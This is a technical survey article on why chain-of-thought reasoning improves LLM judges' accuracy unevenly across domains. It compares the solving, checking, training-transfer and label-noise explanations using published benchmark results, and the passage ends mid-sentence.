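# Partly checkable evaluation tasks as a test of why reasoning helps AI judges

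## Reasoning judges and tasks that can only partly be checked

A judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts another model's output. Developers use judges to rank systems, pick the best of several answers and supply the reward in training, largely because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Some judges give their verdict almost at once, while a reasoning judge first writes out a chain of reasoning, in a mode that its developers trained for the purpose or that a user can switch on. Reasoning judges are much more accurate than other judges on mathematics and code, but on several other kinds of task they are barely more accurate, and sometimes less accurate.

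Nobody has settled why reasoning helps AI judges so much more on some tasks than on others. The judge may be solving the task itself, checking explicit criteria one at a time, or reusing skills from its training on mathematics and code. Alternatively, the labels on other tasks may be too noisy to show a gain.

Measuring any of this requires a gold label, a verdict that researchers treat as correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from answer keys and code tests. The researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each hard question, graded them, and kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The judge sees each right–wrong pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a position. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as an error. The reasoning gain is the accuracy of a judge with reasoning minus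 the accuracy of the same judge, or a matched one, without reasoning on the same items.

### What the switch changes

The cleanest comparisons use Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The same weights serve both modes, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, so model size and architecture also stay fixed. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block and then answers. With thinking off, the chat software inserts an empty block, and the model, which was trained on that pattern, answers directly.

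Even so, judges tested "without reasoning" usually still do some. In the main comparison below, the prompt for the non-reasoning mode requests a short explanation before the verdict, which may already provide some of the benefit of reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing written explanations generally made judges less consistent on an easier set of items, with mixed results on a harder one. Although this result concerns consistency rather than accuracy, it is a reason to read the gains below as the effect of long reasoning over brief reasoning.

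### The uneven gain

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models as judges, with and without reasoning, on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The judge read a prompt and two responses and named the better one. With reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model.

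These averages combine domains with very different gains. Zhang and colleagues plot the gain in each domain against the extra tokens used, and the largest gains on all three benchmarks are in mathematics and coding. The gains in safety and knowledge are small, and some are negative. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of domains. Mathematics and code make up 48% of their RewardBench pairs but only about a quarter of their JudgeBench pairs, and half of the JudgeBench pairs test knowledge.

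Their case studies give some idea of how the judge reaches a verdict. One problem depends on how many factors of 7 there are in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed answer, which miscounted the contribution of 49 (7 × 7). With reasoning, the judge computed 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other answer. On a medical question about tuning forks, by contrast, the judge reasoned at length and made the wrong choice. These cases are hand-picked, and the first fits more than one explanation of why reasoning helped, because the judge both worked out the answer and located the faulty step.

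In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report numerical results by category for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used the same prompt content in thinking and non-thinking modes and presented every RewardBench pair in both orders. RewardBench's Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version.

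| Accuracy (%), without → with thinking | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.97 → 83.03 | 86.45 → 93.02 | 95.11 → 96.09 | 93.95 → 93.85 |
| Chat Hard | 44.52 → 46.60 | 46.60 → 60.14 | 60.09 → 78.78 | 56.47 → 67.34 |
| Safety | 47.77 → 48.11 | 71.59 → 71.69 | 84.19 → 87.70 | 78.58 → 83.01 |
| Reasoning | 51.53 → 70.32 | 65.79 → 86.92 | 77.06 → 96.08 | 73.29 → 93.61 |
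| Mean of the four | 51.95 → 62.02 | 67.61 → 77.94 | 79.11 → 89.66 | 75.57 → 84.45 |

Reasoning adds roughly 19 to 21 points on mathematics and code at every model size. On Safety, it adds almost nothing in the two smaller models and about four points in the largest. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues, but those for Chat Hard fit less well, since the gain there rises from 2 points to 14 and then 19 as the model grows. Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap. Their own figures contradict this, because mathematics and code gain more at every size, though the two categories are nearly level at 4 billion parameters. The benefit of reasoning for judges is therefore not limited to mathematics and code.

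Part of the gain comes from less guessing. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict on 76.4% of the sampled Reasoning pairs without thinking and 96.4% with thinking. On ordinary chat, it kept its verdict 95.25% of the time in both modes.

A written safety rubric raised the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter model's safety score to 95.34%, well above the 87.70% it reached by thinking. The rubric helped the 1.7-billion model in the same way but made the smallest model worse. On mathematics and code, a reference answer from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the non-thinking 4-billion model's score from 77.06% to 85.65%, less than half the gain from thinking. The judge seems to have lacked a clear standard for safety more than it lacked time to think, while in mathematics and code a reference answer did not fully replace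 working through the responses.

Both studies use small models, and the size of these gains may not carry over to the much stronger judges now in use.

### Why mathematics and chat are a poor comparison

The table does not establish that reasoning helps judges by helping them check answers. Mathematics is more checkable than chat, but the two also differ in at least three other ways: subject, difficulty and the quality of the gold labels.

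Reasoning can look useless for chat if the model tested already finds the task easy. The 4-billion-parameter model scores 95% on Chat without reasoning, which leaves little room for improvement. The 0.6-billion-parameter model starts at 64% and gains 19 points with reasoning, as much as it gains on mathematics and code.

Label quality varies just as much. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to build each domain. For mathematics, the researchers used majority voting and then checked every item by hand. For precise instruction following, small programs tested whether a response obeyed its constraint. For factuality, they kept a label when two language models agreed on it, and spot-checked the results. For Focus, which covers staying on topic, they instructed a model to produce off-topic responses and verified the method but not every instance. If reasoning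 raises scores less on factuality than on mathematics, it may be failing to improve the judge, or the judge may be right where the label is wrong.

The knowledge questions in JudgeBench partly separate two of these factors. Their labels come from an answer key and are in principle as clean as those for mathematics, yet Zhang and colleagues find little gain from reasoning on knowledge questions. An answer key is therefore not enough for reasoning to help. The judge does not see the key, and although it can work out a sum by thinking longer, it cannot derive a fact it never learned. Adding more subjects of this kind would not help much to separate the factors, because each subject brings its own difficulty and its own labels.

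### Several criteria, one response

A better comparison keeps the response and the judge fixed and varies the criterion, the single requirement being judged. A criterion is checkable if a program, a calculation or agreed evidence can settle whether the response meets it. A partly checkable task has some checkable criteria and others that depend on interpretation or taste.

Suppose a shop wants a friendly product note about a kettle, at most 100 words long, that states the price twice and makes one factual claim. A word counter can check the length. A text search can check the price, once the shop has decided whether "under forty euros" counts as stating it. If the note claims that the kettle boils a litre in three minutes, a judge can check that only with outside evidence, such as a stopwatch test or the manufacturer's test data. Deciding whether the note makes exactly one claim takes some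 interpretation, because "our quietest kettle yet" could be a claim or just sales talk. Friendliness is a matter of taste, so sensible readers can disagree about it, and a gold label for it is at best a majority opinion.

If reasoning improves a judge's verdicts on the word limit but not on friendliness, the subject of the text cannot explain the difference, because both verdicts are about the same note. The two criteria can still differ in difficulty and label quality, which researchers have to measure, but this is a smaller problem than the one that arises when comparing mathematics with chat. The comparison requires a separate verdict on each criterion. A single overall preference mixes them, and somebody then has to decide how much friendliness justifies an extra ten words. Tan and colleagues propose putting instruction following before correctness and correctness before style, but a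 rule of that sort hides the differences between criteria that are of interest here.

Three existing kinds of task can only partly be checked. One is constraint following, in which the judge decides whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit or, in an example from Malik and colleagues, a ban on the letter u. Programs can check many such constraints, but others, such as a request for a formal tone, need a reader's judgment.

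Long factual answers, such as biographies or medical explanations, can contain dozens of claims that a source might confirm or refute. But readers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer focuses on the facts that matter and leaves out nothing important.

In code review, the judge assesses a program or a proposed change to one. Tests can largely determine whether the code works, but not whether it is readable or well designed.

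### Scoring verdicts when most criteria are satisfied

Plain accuracy is a sensible measure for pairs, since every pair contains one better and one worse response. It is misleading for single criteria, because a capable model satisfies most of what a user asks for. If the gold labels for 100 verdicts on notes like the one above mark 90 criteria as satisfied and 10 as violated, a lenient judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches no violations. A discerning judge that is right about 80% of each group, or 72 of the satisfied criteria and 8 of the violated ones, is only 80% accurate.

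| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The lenient judge has the higher accuracy, although it found no violations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on satisfied cases and the accuracy on violated cases. For the lenient judge, it is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance level. If the lenient column were a model without reasoning and the discerning column the same model with reasoning, the gain from reasoning would be −10 points in accuracy and +30 points in balanced accuracy.

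Macro-F1 takes a different route. For each class of verdict it computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases that the judge rightly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there and FN those it should have put there and did not. It then averages the F1 for "satisfied" with the F1 for "violated". For the discerning judge these are 144/164 = 0.88 and 16/36 = 0.44, so the average is 0.66. The weakness of this measure is that it moves with the mix of cases. Give the same judge 50 satisfied and 50 violated criteria, let it stay right on 80% of each, and its macro-F1 rises to 0.80 while its balanced accuracy does not move. Macro-F1 scores from two datasets with different shares of violations are therefore hard to compare.

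Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for the balanced measure on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy*. In one of their real cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items contained violations, and one judge caught 76% of them while another caught 57%. The first judge scored lower on accuracy (0.85 against 0.90) and macro-F1 (0.68 against 0.71), but higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). They also show that when a judge estimates how often two models break a rule, the estimated difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). For the discerning judge that factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6.

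A drawback of balanced accuracy is that the rare class carries half the weight. With only 10 violations in the data, changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by 5 points, so a modest gain from reasoning on a rarely violated criterion may reflect only one or two changed verdicts.

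## Does the judge solve the task itself or check the response against criteria?

A judge that reasons before its verdict could be solving the task itself or checking the response. On the solving account, it works out its own answer to the user's question and favours the response that matches that answer. On the checking account, it applies criteria to the response one at a time. Only solving can be done before the judge has seen a response. The factors-of-7 problem described earlier fits either account.

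The solving account offers a simple explanation for the uneven gain. Reasoning makes language models much better at solving mathematics and coding problems. If judging mostly consists of solving, reasoning should also improve verdicts on those problems, but it should do little for knowledge questions, because thinking longer cannot supply a missing fact.

### How closely judging follows solving

In an early test from 2024, Tan and colleagues asked four models, all now far behind the best, to solve the JudgeBench questions directly, then compared the results with the same models' accuracy as judges. The judging prompt told each model to write its own reference answer first, which encouraged the judges to solve the questions themselves.

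| Accuracy (%), solver → judge | Overall | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 → 56.57 | 58.93 → 75.00 | 73.81 → 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 → 64.29 | 60.71 → 66.07 | 88.10 → 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 → 56.86 | 67.86 → 69.64 | 66.67 → 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 → 47.14 | 37.50 → 64.29 | 64.29 → 26.19 |

One figure here differs from the published one because Llama's solver scores for reasoning and mathematics appear to be swapped in the original. The 63.27% printed under mathematics equals 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, but it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 56 mathematics questions.

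Every model except Gemini has similar overall scores as a judge and as a solver, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a solution is closely related to the ability to find one. But the models do better as judges in mathematics and better as solvers in coding. The researchers attribute this to logical errors in mathematics being easier to spot and code being harder to evaluate.

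Guessing could also explain the judges' lead over the solvers in mathematics. Suppose a judge picks the right response whenever it can solve the problem. If it always picks the wrong response on the remaining problems, its score equals the solver's. If it guesses on those problems and keeps its guess when the order of the responses changes, it is right about half of them. For GPT-4o in mathematics, these two cases give a range from 58.9% to 79.5%, which includes the observed 75.0%. The other three models also fall within their ranges, so a separate skill at finding errors isn't needed to explain the mathematics results.

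In coding, all four judges fall below the bottom of the range. They could often write a working program but still failed to recognise one. The set has only 42 coding pairs, but each model falls short by between 6 and 16 pairs. This is probably because a correct program can take many forms. A judge that has computed 8 can immediately match it to a response ending in 8, but having its own working program is not enough to determine whether a differently written one works.

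Tan and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, keeping only questions that Claude sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The solving account predicts Claude's larger drop, since a model that cannot reliably solve a question should not be able to judge it reliably either. But a model may also be unusually bad at detecting its own mistakes, which would produce the same drop.

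*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well twelve models judged pairs of responses to college-level exam questions (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Models that solved more problems generally judged better. When the prompt included the correct answer, the average judging accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 66.7% to 94.5%.

The paper describes solving ability as the bottleneck for judging. That seems fair for the six 32-billion-parameter models, which all reached between 92% and 97% accuracy when given the correct answer. The six 7-billion-parameter models reached only 83% to 92% with the same help, so comparing a response with a known answer evidently takes some skill too. A judge that works by checking would also benefit from the answer, because it provides an excellent criterion, such as "the result must be 8".

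### A judge that only compares answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the solving account into a mathematical model with three assumptions. They call the judge a latent solver because it is given a question and a response but no correct answer, and so has to supply the standard itself.

The judge first answers the task's question itself, independently of the response it is judging. Its answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence. When the judge is wrong, each of the k − 1 wrong answers is equally likely, where k is the number of possible answers. The judge then approves the response if the two answers match and rejects it otherwise.

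The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A judge at chance has an AUC of 0.5.

Let h be the probability that the judge approves a correct response. This happens exactly when the judge's own answer is correct, so h = c. Let f be the probability that the judge approves a wrong response. This happens when its own answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − c, and matches the wrong response, which then has probability 1/(k − 1). So f = (1 − c)/(k − 1).

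Now take one correct and one wrong response. The correct one scores higher if the judge approves it and rejects the other, which happens with probability h(1 − f). The two tie if the judge approves both or rejects both, with probability hf + (1 − h)(1 − f). Adding the first probability to half the second gives

AUC = ½(1 + h − f) = ½[1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)].

For a judge that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, f is 0.3/3 = 0.1 and the AUC is ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.80. Chen and colleagues also write the AUC as ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)), which gives 0.5 + 1.8/6 = 0.80. Because the judge only approves or rejects, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the average of h and 1 − f.

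The second form shows that the AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c exceeds 1/k, so a judge must answer the questions better than chance to judge responses better than chance. The AUC also rises with the number of possible answers. At a competence of 0.7, it is 0.70 for two-option questions and approaches 0.85 as that number grows without limit, because two wrong answers then almost never match.

Real models often make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data. If the judge shares the response's wrong answer in 25% of cases rather than 10%, the AUC in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.725. Random noise in the scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

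The researchers tested the ceiling using answers that Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave while another program repeatedly rewrote its instructions. The judges were Haiku itself and the larger Claude Sonnet. To estimate c, the researchers had each judge answer the questions alone.

| Task and judge | Possible answers | Own accuracy | Ceiling | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
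| Factual questions, Sonnet | unlimited | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, Haiku | unlimited | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA, Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA, Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

Four of the five results are at or below the ceiling. Haiku on GPQA exceeds it by 0.10, and Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that a judge that only detects how hard a question is can appear to tell correct responses from wrong ones, because correct responses are more common on easy questions. Comparing correct and wrong responses to the same question removes this effect, but GPQA had only one response per question. The second is that seeing a worked response helps the judge solve the question, so its competence is higher while grading than when it works alone.

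Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the model hard to refute. Noise can account for any result below the ceiling, and question difficulty or help from the response can account for a result above it. The model fits the factual questions only loosely, since Haiku answered more of them correctly than Sonnet but was clearly the worse judge.

If judges solve the task themselves, the sharpest prediction is that their judging should fall to chance when they lack the competence to solve it. The research mathematics result supports this, as do results from four open models from other developers. These models answered between 8% and 21% of the same mathematics questions correctly, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions they answered 33% to 80% correctly, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. Chen and colleagues call the mathematics results near-random, but the two lowest AUCs, 0.31 and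 0.32, are well below chance (0.5). Those two judges tended to favour wrong answers, which this account can explain only if the judge makes the same mistakes as the response.

A reasoning judge's measured competence depends heavily on how researchers count unfinished questions, because these judges often run out of tokens before they answer. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished questions as unsolved. Using the 84.0% figure would have raised Sonnet's ceiling to 0.89.

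### What reasoning should add if judges only solve

The formula also predicts the reasoning gain, although Chen and colleagues did not compare judges with and without reasoning. If reasoning raises competence by some amount, the AUC should rise by that amount multiplied by k/(2(k − 1)), which is two thirds for four-option questions. Raising competence from 0.5 to 0.7 would then raise the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80.

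Sun and colleagues publish figures that allow a rough test. Their twelve models include two ordinary Qwen2.5 models and two models of the same sizes that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. When a judge must choose between a correct and a wrong response to the same question, the AUC equals the judge's accuracy, provided it breaks ties at random. The predictions below assume ten options for MMLU-Pro, four for GPQA and unlimited possible answers for MATH.

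| Gain of the reasoning model (points) | Solving | Judging, predicted | Judging, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 7B | +8.4 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| MATH, 7B | +22.1 | +11.1 | +16.4 |
| GPQA, 7B | +27.6 | +18.4 | −4.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | +8.9 | +4.9 | +8.0 |
| MATH, 32B | +16.4 | +8.2 | +20.2 |
| GPQA, 32B | +25.6 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

On competition mathematics, the judges improved more than their better solving would predict. On graduate-level science, they improved less than predicted, and the smaller model became a slightly worse judge even though it solved almost twice as many problems. The comparison is crude because the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning and received different judging prompts. Still, the formula's errors are in opposite directions on the two subjects, so a single correction would not fix both. The judges seem to benefit from something besides better solving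 in mathematics, while something seems to prevent them from using their solutions in science.

### Solving a problem and still misjudging it

If a judge simply compared responses with its own answer, it would hardly ever misjudge a response to a problem it can solve. Sun and colleagues measured the probability that a model's judgment is wrong given that the model solved the problem when asked directly, P(j = 0 | s = 1). They call this the solve-to-judge gap.

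Averaged over the three subjects, the gap ranged from 13.9% for the best of the twelve models to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was widest on GPQA, where even the best model misjudged 24.1% of the problems it had solved. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model misjudged 47.2% of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

One example gives the point (4, 7) on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 and asks for the sum of the coordinates of the matching point on y = f(x). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it correctly, finding that f(8) = 2 and answering 10. When it judged two responses to the same problem, it praised the steps of the one that answered 4 and criticised the other for arriving at (8, 2), the point the model had found in its own solution.

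A defender of the solving account can reply that the judge had the ability to solve the task but did not use it. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving less well when they are also evaluating responses. On this view, reasoning helps because it lets the judge do the solving it would otherwise skip. The gap is smaller in the reasoning models, at 16.0% against 29.0% with 32 billion parameters and 30.2% against 37.3% with 7 billion.

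Their figures also imply how often the judges were right on problems they could not solve, assuming that all the rates refer to the same items. On GPQA, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model judged correctly on 63% of the problems it could solve and 51% of those it could not, compared with 75% and 42% for the reasoning model. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model did better than the ordinary one on solved problems (83% against 76%) and about the same on unsolved ones (60% against 59%). Solved problems are also easier, and the two models did not solve the same ones, but this is roughly the pattern we would expect if judges solve the task themselves.

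The pattern does not hold on MATH, where the reasoning model judged correctly on 93% of the problems it had solved and 93% of those it had failed to solve. The second figure comes from only 45 problems. It may mean that the judge found faulty steps without having its own solution, which would fit the checking explanation, or that the responses helped it enough to finish the problem.

Sun and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve each problem before judging, and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 examples, giving half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. The gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%. Rewarding only the solution widened it to 44.5% and lowered judging accuracy on problems with known answers from 56.7% to 53.4%.

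The advantage of the combined reward is good evidence that a judge can benefit from solving the task first. It is weaker evidence about what reasoning judges do when nobody tells them to solve it, because the training imposed that procedure. The measure is also ambiguous, since the gap narrows whenever verdicts improve, whatever the reason. The solution reward failed on its own, which suggests that a model has to learn separately how to connect a solution to a verdict.

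Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the solving account in *Do Before You Judge*. They argue that much of the apparent link between solving and judging may come from easy questions. They had eleven judges mark single answers by weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B reached an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer itself and 33% on those it could not. But the judges were lenient, and the share of answers each approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Because the weaker models had also answered most of the easy questions correctly, a lenient judge could do well on those questions without solving them.

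A judge that compares the response with its own answer should excel when it knew the answer and the weaker model got it wrong. In these cases on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 reached F1 scores of only about 60%.

To remove the effect of easy questions, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge answered correctly, J whether it judged correctly and A whether the weaker model's answer was correct. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

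r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

The partial correlation measures how closely solving and judging are related after controlling for the correctness of the judged answer. Lin and colleagues report 33 of these correlations, for eleven judges on exam questions, grade-school mathematics and writing tasks. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. The researchers conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

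That conclusion goes a little too far. Even a perfect latent solver would not produce a correlation of 1, because when its own answer is wrong and the response contains a different wrong answer, it rejects the response and is right by luck. The second half of the study provides a fairer benchmark. It gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference and asked it to compare the response with that answer. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlations were between 0.13 and 0.29 for ordinary judges and rose to between 0.41 and 0.59 when judges worked from their own answers.

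None of the eleven judges was a reasoning judge in the sense used here. They were prompted to think step by step, which may not have been enough to make them solve the question properly. The result therefore does not rule out that long reasoning brings a judge closer to solving the question itself.

Judges did not always improve when they compared responses with their own answers. On MMLU-Pro, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to vary between datasets. A judge whose own answer is wrong will reject a correct response because the two don't match, so solving the task first can make a judge worse on tasks beyond its ability.

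### Checking when there is no answer to find

Suppose a user asks for a summary in exactly two sentences. Many different summaries would satisfy the request, so a judge has no single correct answer to work out. It can still check a response in steps, by finding where each sentence ends, deciding whether the full stop after "Dr." counts, and checking that there are two sentences in total. Writing its own two-sentence summary would not help with any of these steps.

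The latent-solver model, in which a judge accepts only responses that match its own answer, breaks down when many answers are acceptable. Suppose the judge's own answer is always acceptable, but there are 1,000 equally likely acceptable answers. An acceptable response then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the judge's. The judge therefore rejects almost every response, and its AUC is ½(1 + 0.001), or about 0.5. Any judge that does better on such a task must be comparing the response with something other than its own answer.

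Chen and colleagues limit the model to tasks with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They accept that checking is easier than solving where a simple local test exists, such as checking units, a boundary condition or one step of a supplied proof. So even in mathematics, a judge can reject a response without solving the problem if the response gives a speed in kilograms.

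The claim that a judge solves the task itself is worth testing if it means that the judge's accuracy depends on its ability to do what the user asked. When the user asks for two sentences, that means the ability to write two sentences, which is different from the ability to count the sentences in a response. Counting them is also a small problem with a single answer, and the judge does solve it, but if every check is treated as solving, the claim no longer rules anything out.

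Reasoning could help a judge check criteria in simple ways. A judge that writes down each criterion is less likely to forget one, and counting is more reliable than estimating length. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges and found the largest gains from reasoning in mathematics and coding. They also looked through individual cases for signs of what reasoning did, and describe three recurring patterns.

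Reasoning helped when the verdict required explicit verification, such as checking intermediate steps, testing a response for self-consistency or reconciling several criteria. It was largely redundant when surface cues were enough to identify the better response, as in factual recall and short question answering, where the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning. It did harm when it led the judge to bring in irrelevant considerations.

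The cases where reasoning helps fit the checking account, but they do not rule out solving, because a judge can also verify an answer by working it out. On both accounts, reasoning should help little when the choice is obvious. The cases where reasoning hurts are more informative, because the solving account can explain a bad verdict by a wrong solution but does not obviously explain why a judge gets distracted. On the checking account, a judge that has to choose its own criteria can choose bad ones, and it may add more of them the longer it reasons. This would also help explain why a written rubric improved safety verdicts more than reasoning did in the Qwen3 results described earlier.

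Zhang and colleagues rightly call these patterns qualitative evidence, since they chose representative examples after seeing the verdicts and did not count how often each pattern occurred. The presence of a verification step in a chain of reasoning does not show that the step changed the verdict. A causal test would require an intervention, such as forbidding the judge to solve the problem, giving it a wrong solution, or giving it only a list of criteria. The self-reference experiment comes closest to such a test, since Lin and colleagues changed the judge's procedure and observed a change in its verdicts, but they had no matching condition in which the judge worked from criteria.

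Zhang and colleagues also report a less selective result in the same study. They trained a small router program to decide from the question and the two responses whether a judge should reason. On data similar to its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, with roughly half the computation. When the researchers instead prompted the 4-billion-parameter judge to decide which cases needed reasoning, it labelled almost all of them as needing it. The cases that benefit from reasoning therefore have recognisable features, although this judge could not identify them. The router's success does not show whether those features indicate problems to solve or criteria to check.

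### Tasks that separate the two accounts

Math problems with a single final answer are a poor test of whether a judge solves the task itself or checks the response against criteria. The correct answer is both the solution and the main criterion for judging a response, so a judge that gets better at solving will tend to get better at checking, and vice versa.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for tasks with many acceptable answers and explicit criteria, such as the kettle note from the previous section. Writing an excellent note of its own would not tell a judge whether another note stays within 100 words or states the price twice. If reasoning improves the judge's verdicts on those two criteria, the improvement can come from step-by-step checking but not from comparing the note with its own.

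*S2J* extends solving to open tasks. For creative writing and similar requests, Sun and colleagues had the judge write its own response first, and a separate model scored it. The judge earned the solving reward if its response's score was closer to that of the better response than to that of the worse one. Accuracy on human preferences reached 64.3% with the combined reward, against 62.7% with the verdict reward alone and 60.4% before training. A judge's own attempt may therefore be somewhat useful as a standard of quality even where it cannot serve as an answer key. However, the 1.6-point gain is in overall preference accuracy, which cannot show whether the attempt helped the judge recognise good style or notice a broken instruction. Distinguishing these effects requires a separate verdict on each criterion and a measure of how well the same model meets that criterion in its own responses.

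## Training history, label errors and what each explanation predicts

Under the training account, reasoning improves a judge's verdicts where judging resembles the mathematics and code on which the judge learned to reason. Such a judge might check a computer program carefully but a letter carelessly. Under the label account, reasoning may help about equally on all tasks, but wrong gold labels hide more of the gain on tasks that are hard to check.

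### What models practise when they learn to reason

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful ways of reasoning more likely. This works best on problems that a program can check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an open reasoning model whose training set held 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python coding challenges. A correct response earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with no partial credit for code that passed only some of its tests.

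If the resulting skills don't transfer far beyond these subjects, the gain from reasoning should depend on the subject of the response, not on the criterion. Programs were part of the practice, so reasoning could improve a judge's verdict on a program's readability as well as its correctness. Reasoning should help little with counting the words in a letter, even though the task is simple and has one right answer, because the practice did not include letters. The checking account predicts instead that reasoning will help with the word count but do little for the verdict on readability.

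Zhang and colleagues point out that open models typically learn to reason on automatically marked problems, without explicit training as judges. They conclude from the gains in mathematics and coding that skill at solving problems transfers to judging. But the solving and checking accounts predict those gains too. The strictest version of the training account, in which reasoning helps only in mathematics and coding, does not fit the gains on difficult chat questions in the Qwen3 results described earlier.

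### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, one by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
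| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved science and coding, but it hardly changed instruction following, where the model still had 31 points to gain. This is roughly what the training account predicts. Imitation made the model worse at coding and following instructions, so the training method matters as well as the subject.

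*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training instead on 5,000 chat prompts, with responses scored by a model of human preferences, raised that win rate to 61.2%. However, the chat-trained model also reached 79.2% on MATH500, close to the mathematics-trained model's 79.8%. Similarity between the training and test subjects can explain why chat training helped more with conversation, but not why it helped almost as much as mathematics training on MATH500.

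Even coding does not reliably improve with mathematics training. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle solving but often reduced coding performance. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse.

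Cheng and colleagues explain such results in terms of strategies, such as solving a problem algebraically or searching through every case. In their mathematical model, training on one problem favours the strategies that work there, and this preference carries over to new tasks that the model represents in a similar way. Let S be the set of strategies that training favours most on a new task, and M the set that actually works on it. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability of choosing a working strategy after training is

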